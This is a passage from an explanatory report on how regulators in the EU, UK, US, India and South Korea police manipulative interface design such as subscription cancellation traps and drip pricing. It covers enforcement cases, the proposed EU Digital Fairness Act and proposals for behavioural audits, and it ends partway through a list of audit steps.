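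Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. Beltrán points out that a regulator has to show the effect on users but not the designer's intention. Users can complain to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country. The Commission supervises the very large platforms, which must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to children and to mental health. The Act does not use the phrase "addictive design". *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) traces the legal basis for cases against endless feeds mainly to these duties about risk.

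The DMA bars gatekeepers from using interface design to get around its rules. A phone maker that has to allow other app stores, for instance, can't show a frightening security warning to everyone who tries to use one. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for making users choose between paying and consenting to the use of their data. The decision mainly concerned whether Meta offered a free, less personalised version of equal quality, though critics considered the choice a dark pattern.

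### What Article 25 leaves out

Article 25 reads like a general ban on dark patterns until its second paragraph, which excludes every practice that the consumer directive or the GDPR covers. Suppose an online marketplace has three bad screens:

- Its cookie banner hides the button for refusing. The GDPR covers consent, so this goes to a data protection authority.
- A false countdown hurries shoppers into buying the marketplace's own delivery subscription. The consumer directive covers this, so it goes to a consumer authority.
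- A user who wants to report a counterfeit handbag has to find the form behind seven menus. Nobody is selling the user anything or asking for consent, so Article 25 probably applies.

The exclusion prevents the same design from violating two bans at once. It also means that Article 25 doesn't apply to most of the typical dark patterns, which get people to spend money or give up data.

The rules still overlap. Beltrán lists a pre-ticked consent box as a possible breach of the GDPR, Article 25 and the DMA together. The exclusion makes the Article 25 breach doubtful, but it doesn't extend to the DMA or the duties about systemic risk. If the marketplace were very large, its false countdown could therefore concern both a consumer authority and the Commission. Several of the authorities already meet in a group that advises the Commission on the DMA. Beltrán wants them to issue joint guidance and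 share a database of decisions as well.

The gaps are more serious than the overlaps. The GDPR doesn't apply where a firm uses no personal data. The Digital Services Act's rule on interface design covers only online platforms, which excludes shops that sell only their own goods and many games and apps. The AI Act bans manipulation by AI systems only where significant harm is likely. That leaves the consumer directive, which focuses on decisions to buy and so does not clearly cover a free app that keeps a teenager up two hours late.

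Beltrán proposes a duty of "fairness by design", under which authorities would presume a design unfair unless the firm could show otherwise. This would help inspectors who have no access to a firm's test results, but it would be hard on small shops that installed a countdown plugin and have no test results.

### Cancelling a subscription under present law

The streaming service with six cancellation screens falls under the consumer directive almost by elimination. It is not a platform, and it is far too small to be a gatekeeper. The GDPR might apply to the fifth screen, where subscribers must give a reason for leaving, because the firm doesn't need that information to cancel a subscription, but removing the question would leave the other five screens in place.

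Under the directive, "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract count towards finding a practice aggressive. A consumer authority would also have to show that the screens significantly impair an average consumer's freedom of choice and keep customers who would otherwise have left.

The firm's records would help to show this, since they include its test of the sixth screen and the survey in which 100 subscribers said they had given up. The firm's lawyers would reply that 7,700 of the 10,000 people who faced six screens got through them all, so the average consumer can too. The authority could answer that people can get through the screens without having a free choice, and that the firm added the sixth screen because it changed what people did. Both arguments are serious, and a court could take years to decide between them.

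If a service operates in 20 countries, 20 authorities may have to review the same screens. A consumer protection network lets them coordinate, but each still applies its own country's version of the directive.

### What the authorities have done so far

Data protection authorities have the longest record of acting on interface design. Beltrán describes a €300,000 fine in Italy for a marketing company whose pages displayed a prominent consent button but put "continue without accepting" in small text outside the main banner. In Spain, the authority acted against a site that used pre-ticked boxes and gave visitors no single button to object to the use of their data by 130 companies. The French authority gave several publishers one month to fix their cookie banners. The Norwegian authority acted against sites offering help with matters such as health and domestic violence, where bright "accept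 all" buttons led people in distress to share data about their visits.

The largest of these cases was Ireland's €345 million fine for TikTok. TikTok's designs included children's profiles that were public by default and a visually dominant "Post Now" button. The Irish authority treated these as unfair because they steered children towards the less private option.

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X (formerly Twitter) to pay €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a deceptive blue checkmark, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The checkmark accounted for €45 million of the fine, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The checkmark used to mean that Twitter had verified who was behind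 an account. X began selling it for $8 a month, and the Commission found that this exposed users to impersonation scams. Most of the people misled were readers deciding whom to trust, not customers buying the badge, which may be why Article 25 applied instead of the consumer directive.

Roughly half a million subscribers paying $8 a month bring X €45 million a year, so the DSA fine was noticeable but hardly crushing. X, its parent company and Elon Musk challenged it in court on 16 February 2026, which Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* describes as the first appeal against a DSA fine. On 15 July, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting violations, as BSS reported in *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026),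 so the deadline falls in January 2027.

In early December 2026, the cases against TikTok and Meta are still at the stage of preliminary findings, in which the Commission sets out what it thinks a company has done wrong. The company can then read the file and reply before any final decision.

| Company | Design at issue | Preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Deceptive interfaces on Facebook and Instagram | October 2025 |
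| TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | February 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, including autoplay and infinite scroll | July 2026 |
| TikTok | Children's accounts that adults could see | July 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed | November 2026 |

The February finding, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), is the most instructive about design. Part of the complaint is that TikTok assessed its own risks badly by disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considers TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because they take time and skill to set up. It suggests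 that TikTok switch off infinite scroll after a while, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. Most of these changes would add friction of the kind Sunstein thinks can be good for people.

The European Commission's November finding concerns which videos TikTok's feed recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Amnesty International had found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

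TikTok rejects the findings. It called the February findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In response to the November findings, it said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok, the maximum depends on whose turnover counts. Negreiro and Anaç put TikTok's own turnover at over €30 billion, which would make the maximum about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker applies the percentage to its parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped to take in $186 billion in 2025. That would make the maximum about $11 billion. In *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, Stanciuc (2026) puts Meta's maximum at about $12 billion.

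The Commission opened the TikTok investigation in February 2024, and more than two and a half years later users are still waiting for a final decision on addictive design. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, blames the way the DSA works, because platforms write their own risk reports and the Commission then has to prove them inadequate without having first set clear standards. Dittmer presents Amnesty's research as her own organisation's and is not a neutral observer, but Beltrán's account supports her point about standards. It found that the Commission had not published any of the guidelines on particular dark patterns that the DSA allows it to issue.

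Investigations, as well as formal decisions, can lead companies to change a design. In 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into a TikTok programme that rewarded people for using the app, because it might be addictive for children. TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU without being fined.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposed Act would repeal the 2005 consumer directive and put most of its content into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would also add a chapter on digital practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the Act and can amend it first. It would apply 12 months after coming into force. Even if they agreed within a year, firms would have until late 2028 to comply.

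Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to that of the DSA's Article 25 but, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including those that run shops, games and streaming services.

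Annex I would blacklist ten deceptive designs as unfair in all circumstances, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. A draft that leaked two days earlier also covered free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). An authority would have to show only that a firm used a listed design, not how the design affected the average consumer.

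The Commission could add designs to this blacklist by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the legislators give it. At present, only the legislators can change the blacklist in the consumer directive. Delegated acts would be useful because designers invent new tricks faster than parliaments pass laws. But EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislators, and a firm could argue in court that a new outright ban is one of them.

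Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital chapter. It resembles the DMA's rule for gatekeepers but would cover ordinary traders. If a video app had to offer a switch for turning off autoplay, for example, it couldn't put the switch five menus deep.

The Commission would also gain the power to investigate and punish some infringements itself. It can do this only if the rules apply directly, which is a main reason for replacing the directive with a regulation. It could fine a firm up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, as under the DSA. For cases that national authorities handle together, member states would have to allow fines of at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned. The Commission would then both extend the blacklist and enforce it, which raises the question of who oversees the Commission.

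*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the regulation and the delegated acts, but considers the Commission's power to update the blacklist too narrow because it covers only digital practices. If gyms started requiring members to cancel in person at 7 a.m., the Commission couldn't add that practice. Sibony and colleagues would let it update the whole list. They also call the Act's title a misnomer, since the Act would govern offline commercial practices as well.

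Read literally, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would leave little of Article 25 of the DSA. Article 25 excludes whatever the old directive covers, and references to that directive in other laws would become references to the new regulation. Article 25 would then exclude whatever the new regulation covers, including nearly every manipulative interface that a business shows to consumers. The duties about systemic risk would remain. The legislators may not want this result, and they could prevent it by adding a sentence.

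### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and "streaks" that reward daily use. Under the proposal, continuing to use a service can also count as a commercial decision. This would close part of the gap that Beltrán describes, because an authority could act for the sleepless teenager even if she never bought anything.

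Firms would mostly have to let people turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, an association of digital rights groups, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves too much to users. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with awkward settings, annoyed users, and eventually a campaign to weaken the law because of that annoyance. She also worries that firms will use the off switch as a defence when accused of manipulation.

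The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. The figure is a poor guide to what most users want because it covers only people who already saw a problem.

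The research on defaults mostly supports Domínguez de Olazábal, since it suggests that most people would leave autoplay on, including some who would not have chosen it. The Commission's case against TikTok also supports this position, since it rests partly on the view that optional tools don't work well enough. Elsewhere, the proposal does use a protective default, requiring games aimed at children to disable paid virtual currencies for them until a parent approves.

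Many people like autoplay, and an off switch doesn't inconvenience them. If the feature were off by default, they could still turn it on once, with one click. The change would mainly hurt firms whose income depends on people who never think about the setting.

The critics differ over the rule on vulnerable consumers, which would cover people whose judgment is impaired by a sufficiently grave misfortune or circumstance, or who are vulnerable because of disability, age or credulity. Sibony and colleagues see progress in this because it recognises that a person's situation can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion or loneliness can be enough to change how someone responds to pressure, and that companies can detect such states. A bad day probably wouldn't be grave enough to meet the test, though a personalised feed might still respond to the user's mood.

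Consumer groups are more positive overall. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* and names "complex cancellation processes" among the practices that need clear limits. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including lost time, or about €30 per person in the EU.

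Businesses have reasons both to support and to oppose the proposal. One regulation is simpler to follow than 27 national laws, and in 2025 the trade associations BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce joined BEUC in calling for updated rules on cross-border enforcement. But 12 months is a short time for every online business in the EU to check and redesign its screens. The Commission accepted the industry's argument about disrupted business models before it published the proposal, and that argument has had the most influence so far.

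### The six cancellation screens under the proposal

The streaming service would clearly fall under Article 10, because it is a trader with an online interface. The blacklist might settle the case, because four of the six screens try to change the subscriber's mind: the reminder of unfinished series, the discount, the suggestion to pause, and the large "Keep my plan" button. That looks like a repeated attempt to get people to reverse a decision. If an authority agreed, it would not matter that 7,700 out of 10,000 people got through.

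The firm could argue that it asks only once and spreads the information over several pages. It could also reduce the six screens to one, which would be much easier to defend.

The possible fine depends on where the firm does business. Suppose it earns $48 million a year worldwide, of which $12 million comes from three EU countries. In a joint case, the national maximum could be as low as 4 percent of $12 million, or $480,000. The Commission could fine the firm up to 6 percent of $48 million, or about $2.9 million, but it could act only against widespread infringements with a "Union dimension". Under the current cooperation rules, this means likely harm in at least two thirds of member states that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. If the new rules keep that definition, only national authorities could fine a firm that does business in just three EU countries.

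A determined firm would look for a design that isn't on the blacklist. It might let subscribers cancel with one click but require them to come back 48 hours later to confirm. An authority could challenge this under the general ban as soon as the Act applied, though it would have to show that the delay was likely to distort people's decisions. If enough firms copied the design, the Commission could add it to the blacklist, and the next authority wouldn't have to prove the effect.

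## Who polices interface design elsewhere?

Governments outside the EU control interface design in three main ways, and most combine them. One is to impose a general duty on firms, such as treating customers fairly, and let them decide how to design their screens. Another is to ban specific patterns, as the proposed EU blacklist would. In the third, an authority enforces a broadly worded law case by case, and other firms infer from the outcomes what it will tolerate.

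| Authority | Main approach | What it must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Banned practices, plus a general ban on unfair ones | For a banned practice, only that the firm used it | Fines of up to 10% of global turnover, refunds, binding orders |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | General duty | That the firm didn't act to deliver good outcomes | Fines, compensation, limits on the firm's business |
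| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Case by case | Deception, unfairness or a breach of a narrower law | Court orders and, under some laws, refunds and penalties |
| California's privacy agency and attorney general | Consent through dark patterns is void | That the design substantially impaired people's choice | Fines and orders to change the design |
| India's Central Consumer Protection Authority | List of 13 patterns | That the design fits the list | Notices, refunds, fines |
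| Korea Fair Trade Commission | List of six patterns | That the design fits the list, even if nobody intended it | Corrections, fines, suspension of business |

All of these authorities can open a case themselves, without waiting for a customer to sue.

### A duty to deliver good outcomes

The clearest example of a general duty is the FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 and requires British banks, insurers and other financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial goals, but the duty doesn't ban specific designs such as countdown timers or grey buttons. In its guidance, the FCA warns against sludge and expects leaving a product to be at least as easy as buying it. Firms must also monitor how their customers fare, and their boards must review the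 results every year.

If a savings app used the streaming service's six screens on customers who wanted to close their accounts, the firm would have to find out whether the customers it kept were better off. It could comply with a list of banned patterns without knowing anything about its customers.

The duty has two weaknesses. The term "good outcomes" leaves honest people plenty of room to disagree, as Ruth and Daniel did over FORGOOD. The duty also needs a regulator that knows its firms well. The FCA licenses the firms it supervises and can demand their data at any time, but nobody licenses online furniture shops. Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the duty, though they can take a complaint to the financial ombudsman.

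### The CMA's first fines

The CMA is the main authority for everyone else in the UK. Until April 2025, it had to ask a court to decide whether a firm had broken consumer law. It now decides this itself, and it can fine firms and order refunds. In November 2025 it opened its first eight cases under these powers, all about online pricing.

The first fine went to the AA, which owns two driving schools. Learners who booked lessons online saw a price without the compulsory £3 booking fee, and new customers saw the full price only after choosing lessons and times and entering their details. In April 2026 the CMA fined the AA £4.2 million and ordered it to repay more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learners, about £9 each. The CMA had reduced the fine from £7 million, a 40 percent discount, because the AA admitted the breach and settled early.

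The case took about five months, partly because the CMA had little to prove. British law treats drip pricing, or adding compulsory charges late in a purchase, as automatically unfair. The law firm SHMA explains that the CMA doesn't need to show that the charges would have affected an average consumer's decision.

Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) and Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026) describe other fines from the same group of cases:

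| Firm | Design | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| StubHub | Compulsory ticket fees added at the last step | £889,200 |
| Marks Electrical | Paid extras selected in advance | £720,000 |
| Wayfair | "24-hour" flash sales whose prices stayed as low or lower afterwards | £4.8 million |
| Appliances Direct | "Limited" discount codes that kept reappearing | £1.2 million |

By mid-October 2026 the CMA had settled seven of the eight cases and opened 20 investigations in all, according to Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026). The eighth firm, the ticket site viagogo, is the first to contest a case without seeking a settlement. On 19 November the CMA provisionally found that viagogo had hidden compulsory fees on three websites. The company can now respond, see the evidence and attend a hearing before three decision-makers, one of whom may be the official who led the investigation. It can then appeal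 to a court. Courts have had little chance to test these new powers, because firms that settle don't usually appeal, and StubHub expressly agreed not to.

The investigations seem to have changed designs quickly. The AA's and StubHub's breaches ended in December 2025, a month after the cases opened. The alleged breach on viagogo's UK site ended that month too, but the CMA says it continued on one of the company's international sites until at least July 2026 and on another until the provisional finding.

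### Whether the fines deter anyone

The AA's refunds and fine came to about £4.96 million, compared with £760,000 in hidden fees. If all of those fees were extra income, hiding them would be profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught was below about 15 percent. StubHub owed refunds of about £10 each to more than 50,000 customers, so it took at least £500,000 in fees, and it lost about £1.4 million in total. Its threshold was therefore about 36 percent. The true thresholds are lower, because many customers would have paid the fees even if they had seen them from the start.

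Even so, an ordinary shop's chance of getting caught is probably lower still. In 2023, 46 percent of British online businesses used at least one dripped fee, according to government research that the CMA cites, and 20 investigations can cover only a few of them. To catch more, the CMA uses AI agents that go through online purchases as a customer would and record what they find. According to Osborne Clarke, this monitoring led to the StubHub and Marks Electrical cases.

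The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Euro Car Parks, a parking company, £473,000 for ignoring a formal demand for information for about three months. Some of the company's officers had thought the CMA's emails were a scam and blocked them. The CMA imposed the fine before deciding whether the company had done anything else wrong. The power to fine firms for not answering matters because design cases often depend on a firm's own records.

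### British subscriptions from January 2027

New British rules on subscriptions will take effect on 1 January 2027. *UK PM plans end to 'subscription traps'* (Mann, 2026) reports that firms will have to give clearer information at the start, send regular reminders and make it much easier to leave. Customers will also get 14 days to cancel after a free trial or a long contract renews. The government estimates that people in the UK spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want.

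In early December 2026 the detailed rules, *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026*, were still a draft that both Houses of Parliament had to approve. They apply only to contracts made once the new regime starts. Under them, the streaming service would have to offer a simple exit to someone who joins in February 2027 but not to someone who joined in 2025. It could keep the six screens for its earlier customers, but it could then face a case under the general ban on unfair practices.

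### Joint work on privacy and AI agents

A cookie banner can harm people both as consumers and as owners of personal data, so in 2023 the CMA and the UK's data protection authority, now called the Information Commission, published a joint paper on harmful design. They objected to designs such as biased wording, bundled consent and banners that make refusing harder than accepting. The paper made it harder for a firm to tell one authority that its banner was a matter for the other, though it created no new offence.

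The two authorities now also work with the FCA and the communications regulator, Ofcom, on personal AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping for their users. The four sent ministers a joint letter on 16 November 2026. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK eight days later, the CMA stressed that consumer law applies to these agents just as it does to any other product.

### How Amazon Prime's exit changed

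The FTC relies mainly on its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices and has no general list of banned designs. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. These tests also cover new manipulative designs. In 2021, however, the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of getting refunds under them.

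Subscription cases therefore depend heavily on a narrower law from 2010, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). It requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms clearly, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

The FTC sued Amazon under ROSCA in 2023 over Prime, its $14.99-a-month membership. It accused Amazon of enrolling people without proper consent, using buttons such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It also accused the company of making members click through five pages on a computer, or six on a phone, to cancel. EMARKETER's *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement with FTC over ‘deceptive’ Prime program* reports that staff called the cancellation process "The Iliad". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that one employee, in records the FTC cited, described unwanted enrolments as "an unspoken cancer".

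Amazon and the FTC settled on the fourth day of the jury trial, in September 2025. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. The FTC estimates that 35 million customers were affected, which works out to an average of about $43 each, less than the price of three months of Prime. Two executives must also comply with the order for three years but pay nothing (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). The order originally capped each refund at $51. A revised version raised the cap to $200, with automatic payments from 1 October 2026 (Levine, *FTC Amazon Prime Settlement*, 2026).

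Amazon must now show a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel the same way they joined. Cancelling must not be "difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming". An independent supervisor paid by Amazon checks that it complies.

Amazon maintains that it only has to keep its current process, which is plausible because most of the redesign came before its settlement with the FTC. Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* reports the FTC's allegation that executives rejected clearer designs between 2017 and 2022, and that the company made changes in 2022, while the FTC was investigating it. The investigation probably did more to change the screens than the settlement, though the settlement discourages Amazon from changing them back.

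The case gave other firms less guidance than its size suggests. The FTC objected to Amazon's six-page cancellation process, but the settlement binds only Amazon, and the jury never gave a verdict on the process. A streaming service with three cancellation screens would still not know whether that was too many.

### Why the "click to cancel" rule failed

The FTC had tried to remove this uncertainty with a rule that would have made cancelling any subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, less than a week before most of it was due to apply.

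The court objected to how the FTC had made the rule, not to its content. For rules with a large effect on the economy, the FTC must publish an early analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives for public comment. It had skipped this step, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC’s Negative Option Rule for Procedural Violations* (2025). The judges added that they "certainly do not endorse" deceptive subscription practices, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025). The requirement gives businesses and consumers one of their few chances to challenge a regulator's reasoning before a rule binds them.

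The FTC restarted its rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule in March 2026 and took public comments until 13 April. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) notes that the agency could then propose a rule or drop the idea. Any new rule would need a formal proposal and another round of comments. The current rule is more than 50 years old and covers arrangements such as product-of-the-month clubs.

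The FTC keeps suing firms one by one. A July 2026 complaint concerned a network of apps. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that grew to $45 a month and a cancel button that led nowhere. Some states have gone further. California, for example, has its own click-to-cancel law, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Eighth Circuit Strikes Down FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule*.

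### California's rule on consent

Under California's privacy law, agreement that a firm gets through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. The law defines a dark pattern by its substantial effect on people's ability to choose, so the state doesn't have to prove that anybody lost money. Under the regulations, the more private option also can't take more steps than the less private one, which an inspector can check by counting.

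Honda's American arm paid $632,500 in 2025 to settle several privacy violations with California's privacy agency. One involved a cookie tool that took two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to accept them. Honda agreed to change it. An outside company had supplied the tool, but Honda was responsible for using it.

Voiding consent is a neat remedy because it denies the firm the permission its design was meant to obtain. If 85 percent of visitors click "accept" on a manipulative banner, the firm has permission from none of them. The remedy has limited reach in California, though, because firms there need consent much less often than firms in the EU. They can generally sell an adult's data until the person objects.

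### India's list and its self-audits

India published guidelines in 2023 that prohibit 13 dark patterns under its consumer protection law. TICE News' *26 E-Commerce Giants Declare Zero Dark Patterns* lists them all. Some are specific, such as "basket sneaking", which means adding items to a customer's cart without asking. "Interface interference" and "trick wording" require more judgement, and "rogue malware" has little to do with interface design.

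On 5 June 2025, the Central Consumer Protection Authority told all e-commerce platforms to check themselves against the list within three months and declare the result. That November, 26 platforms declared themselves free of dark patterns. The authority called these declarations "exemplary", according to Free Press Journal's *26 E-Commerce Platforms Declare Full Compliance With Dark Pattern Rules*.

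The declarations were weak evidence. Third Eyesight's *What The Dark Pattern Filings That CCPA Got Reveal About Gaps* points out that the authority set no audit method, standard format or minimum evidence, and didn't require an independent check. A platform could therefore declare its designs fair based only on its own design team's assessment.

The authority later sent notices to 15 large platforms, including Amazon and Flipkart, that were still using dark patterns after declaring that they weren't. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports a total of 997 notices and 14.4 million rupees in refunds. It also reports a fine for a grocery delivery platform that had used basket sneaking and drip pricing. The refunds come to well under $200,000, in a country with hundreds of millions of online shoppers.

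The self-audits may still have been useful in one respect, because a platform that has declared its screens compliant can't easily plead ignorance when an inspector finds a hidden fee. But this helps only if the authority punishes false declarations more severely than honest admissions, and the notices alone don't show that it does.

### South Korea's shorter list

South Korea began with 13 types of dark pattern but put only six into law: hidden renewals, costs revealed bit by bit (drip pricing), preselected options, misleading visual hierarchies, obstacles to cancelling, and repeated requests to change a decision. Its Fair Trade Commission chose six that existing law didn't cover, and worried that broader rules could stifle legitimate marketing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating 'Online Fishing'... Fair Trade Commission Pushes for Amendment*. The rules became law in February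 2025, with a six-month grace period for drip pricing.

The Korea Fair Trade Commission announced that it would also act on violations committed "out of ignorance", according to Asia Business Daily's *Sanctions Imposed Even for Unintentional Violations, but "Dark Patterns Still Pervasive Online"*, which described companies in August 2025 as confused and unprepared. Within weeks, the commission required 36 firms in areas such as streaming, travel and shopping to correct their designs or submit plans for doing so. Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Fair Trade Commission issued ruling against 36 platforms* lists blocked cancellations and partial prices among the problems. The action covered far more firms at once than the CMA's first cases did, although firms that submitted plans had not necessarily corrected their designs yet.

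Three weeks later the commission issued guidelines on how to interpret the six bans. Even a short list evidently needed explaining.

### Rules that an inspector can check

How easy a ban is to enforce seems to depend more on its wording than on whether it belongs to a list. A price either includes the compulsory fee or it doesn't, so the CMA could settle drip pricing cases within months. South Korea's list includes "obstacles to cancelling", but someone has to decide whether a suggestion to pause the subscription is an obstacle or a helpful offer, so the item works like a general duty with a narrow scope. California's rule about equal numbers of steps belongs to a law with a broad definition of dark patterns, yet it is easier to check than most of India's 13 items.

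Easily checked rules leave room for workarounds, as does the EU's proposed blacklist. If the streaming service had to make cancelling take no more clicks than joining, it could offer a single cancel button that opens a chat with a persuasive sales agent. A rule about clicks wouldn't prohibit this, but a duty to deliver good outcomes or the FTC's test for unfairness might. A sensible law would therefore combine precise bans on the common tricks with a broad duty for the rest. British consumer law comes closest, although it has a general ban on unfair practices rather than a duty to deliver good outcomes.

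The British record is the most encouraging so far, but the CMA started with some of the easiest cases. Hidden fees and false deadlines leave clear evidence on the screen, and seven of the eight firms chose not to contest their cases. The CMA has not yet faced a long dispute over a design that shows every price correctly but still wears people down, so its new powers remain untested in such a case.

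## How can an inspector tell a harmful nudge from a helpful one?

Precise bans are easy to check, but under a broad duty, such as treating customers fairly, an inspector has to decide whether a design that hides nothing has still harmed people.

The behavioural economist Stuart Mills (2024), in *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits*, gives two reasons why it is difficult to tell a harmful nudge from a helpful one. People experience the same design differently, and a rule broad enough to stop harmful designs may also discourage helpful ones.

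### Why the screen alone doesn't settle it

*All in one stroke?* (Rossi and Bongard-Blanchy, 2021) gives more detail on the survey in which 406 people judged manipulative screens. Participants rated how likely each design was to influence them and how acceptable it was, on scales from −2 to 2. Autoplay scored 0.72 for influence and 0.74 for acceptability, while a screen that slipped an extra item into the shopping basket scored −0.49 and −1.00. On average, participants objected more to the design they thought less likely to influence them. Individual ratings varied considerably, with most standard deviations above 1.

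The right design also depends on the product. Mills points out that gamblers benefit if a gambling account is easier to close than to open, while a basic savings account may serve people better if it is easier to open than to close.

Mills criticises wording in the EU's Digital Services Act that treats presenting choices "in a non-neutral manner" as exploitative. No page is neutral, so a nervous firm might drop a useful default along with a harmful one. Mills admits there is no evidence yet of firms doing this. The British fines so far give firms little reason to drop helpful designs, because they were for hidden fees, which helpful designs don't need.

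### Broad principles, and evidence that firms follow them

Mills would therefore have regulators set broad principles and make firms show how they meet them. He suggests three:

- Leaving a service should be about as easy as joining it, unless there is a good reason for the difference.
- A design may profit the firm, but it should benefit the user too. Mills calls designs that benefit only or mainly the firm "rent-seeking".
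- A firm may force users to do something, such as create an account, if it can justify this to a regulator on request.

Under the principle of mutual benefit, a firm would have to explain how it measures the benefit to users and show that it designed the screen with that measure in mind. The streaming service with six cancellation screens would fail this test because it measured only how many subscribers stayed.

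Firms can misread broad principles, or follow their wording while defeating their purpose. To address this, Mills proposes the behavioural audit, a structured inspection of how an organisation's choice architecture affects the people who use it.

Lawyers may find this too cautious. As Mills acknowledges, Luguri and Strahilevitz think that experts broadly agree on the common dark patterns and that many already break US law. If so, authorities mainly need to enforce that law. This seems right for false countdowns, which an authority can ban without auditing anyone, but not for an offer of three months at half price, which some departing subscribers will want. Even Luguri and Strahilevitz call for audits, because proving wrongdoing requires examining a firm's processes.

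Busch and Fletcher (2024), in *Harmful Online Choice Architecture*, take a middle position, with specific bans for the obvious cases and a more flexible standard for the rest. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies. Amazon and TikTok were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, though they may not have welcomed all of its ten principles:

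1. Don't limit the rules to intentional harm.
2. Say how a design has to affect users, and include more than deception.
3. Say what kind of harm counts, and to whom.
4. Accept that people have limited time and attention.
5. Judge designs in context, since the same technique can help or harm.
6. Make legal rights easy to use.
7. Look at the user's whole path through a service.
8. Consider special rules for automated personalisation.
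9. Encourage firms to test how designs affect users, require it in some cases, and let regulators see the results.
10. Avoid laws that overlap or contradict each other.

If Ruth had looked at the whole path, she would not have approved the sixth cancellation screen without considering the other five. The principle about testing matters most to an inspector because it gives her access to evidence that she can't see on the screen.

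### An audit in six steps

Mills leaves the details of the method to further research, but his article and Busch and Fletcher's report suggest most of what an audit needs. For the streaming service, it might go like this:

1. Choose a task that users want to complete, in this case cancelling a subscription.
2. Go through the task and record every screen, with the clicks, time and reading it requires. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024) adds four psychological costs: searching for information, deciding between unclear options, the mental effort of meeting requirements, and feelings such as stress or stigma.
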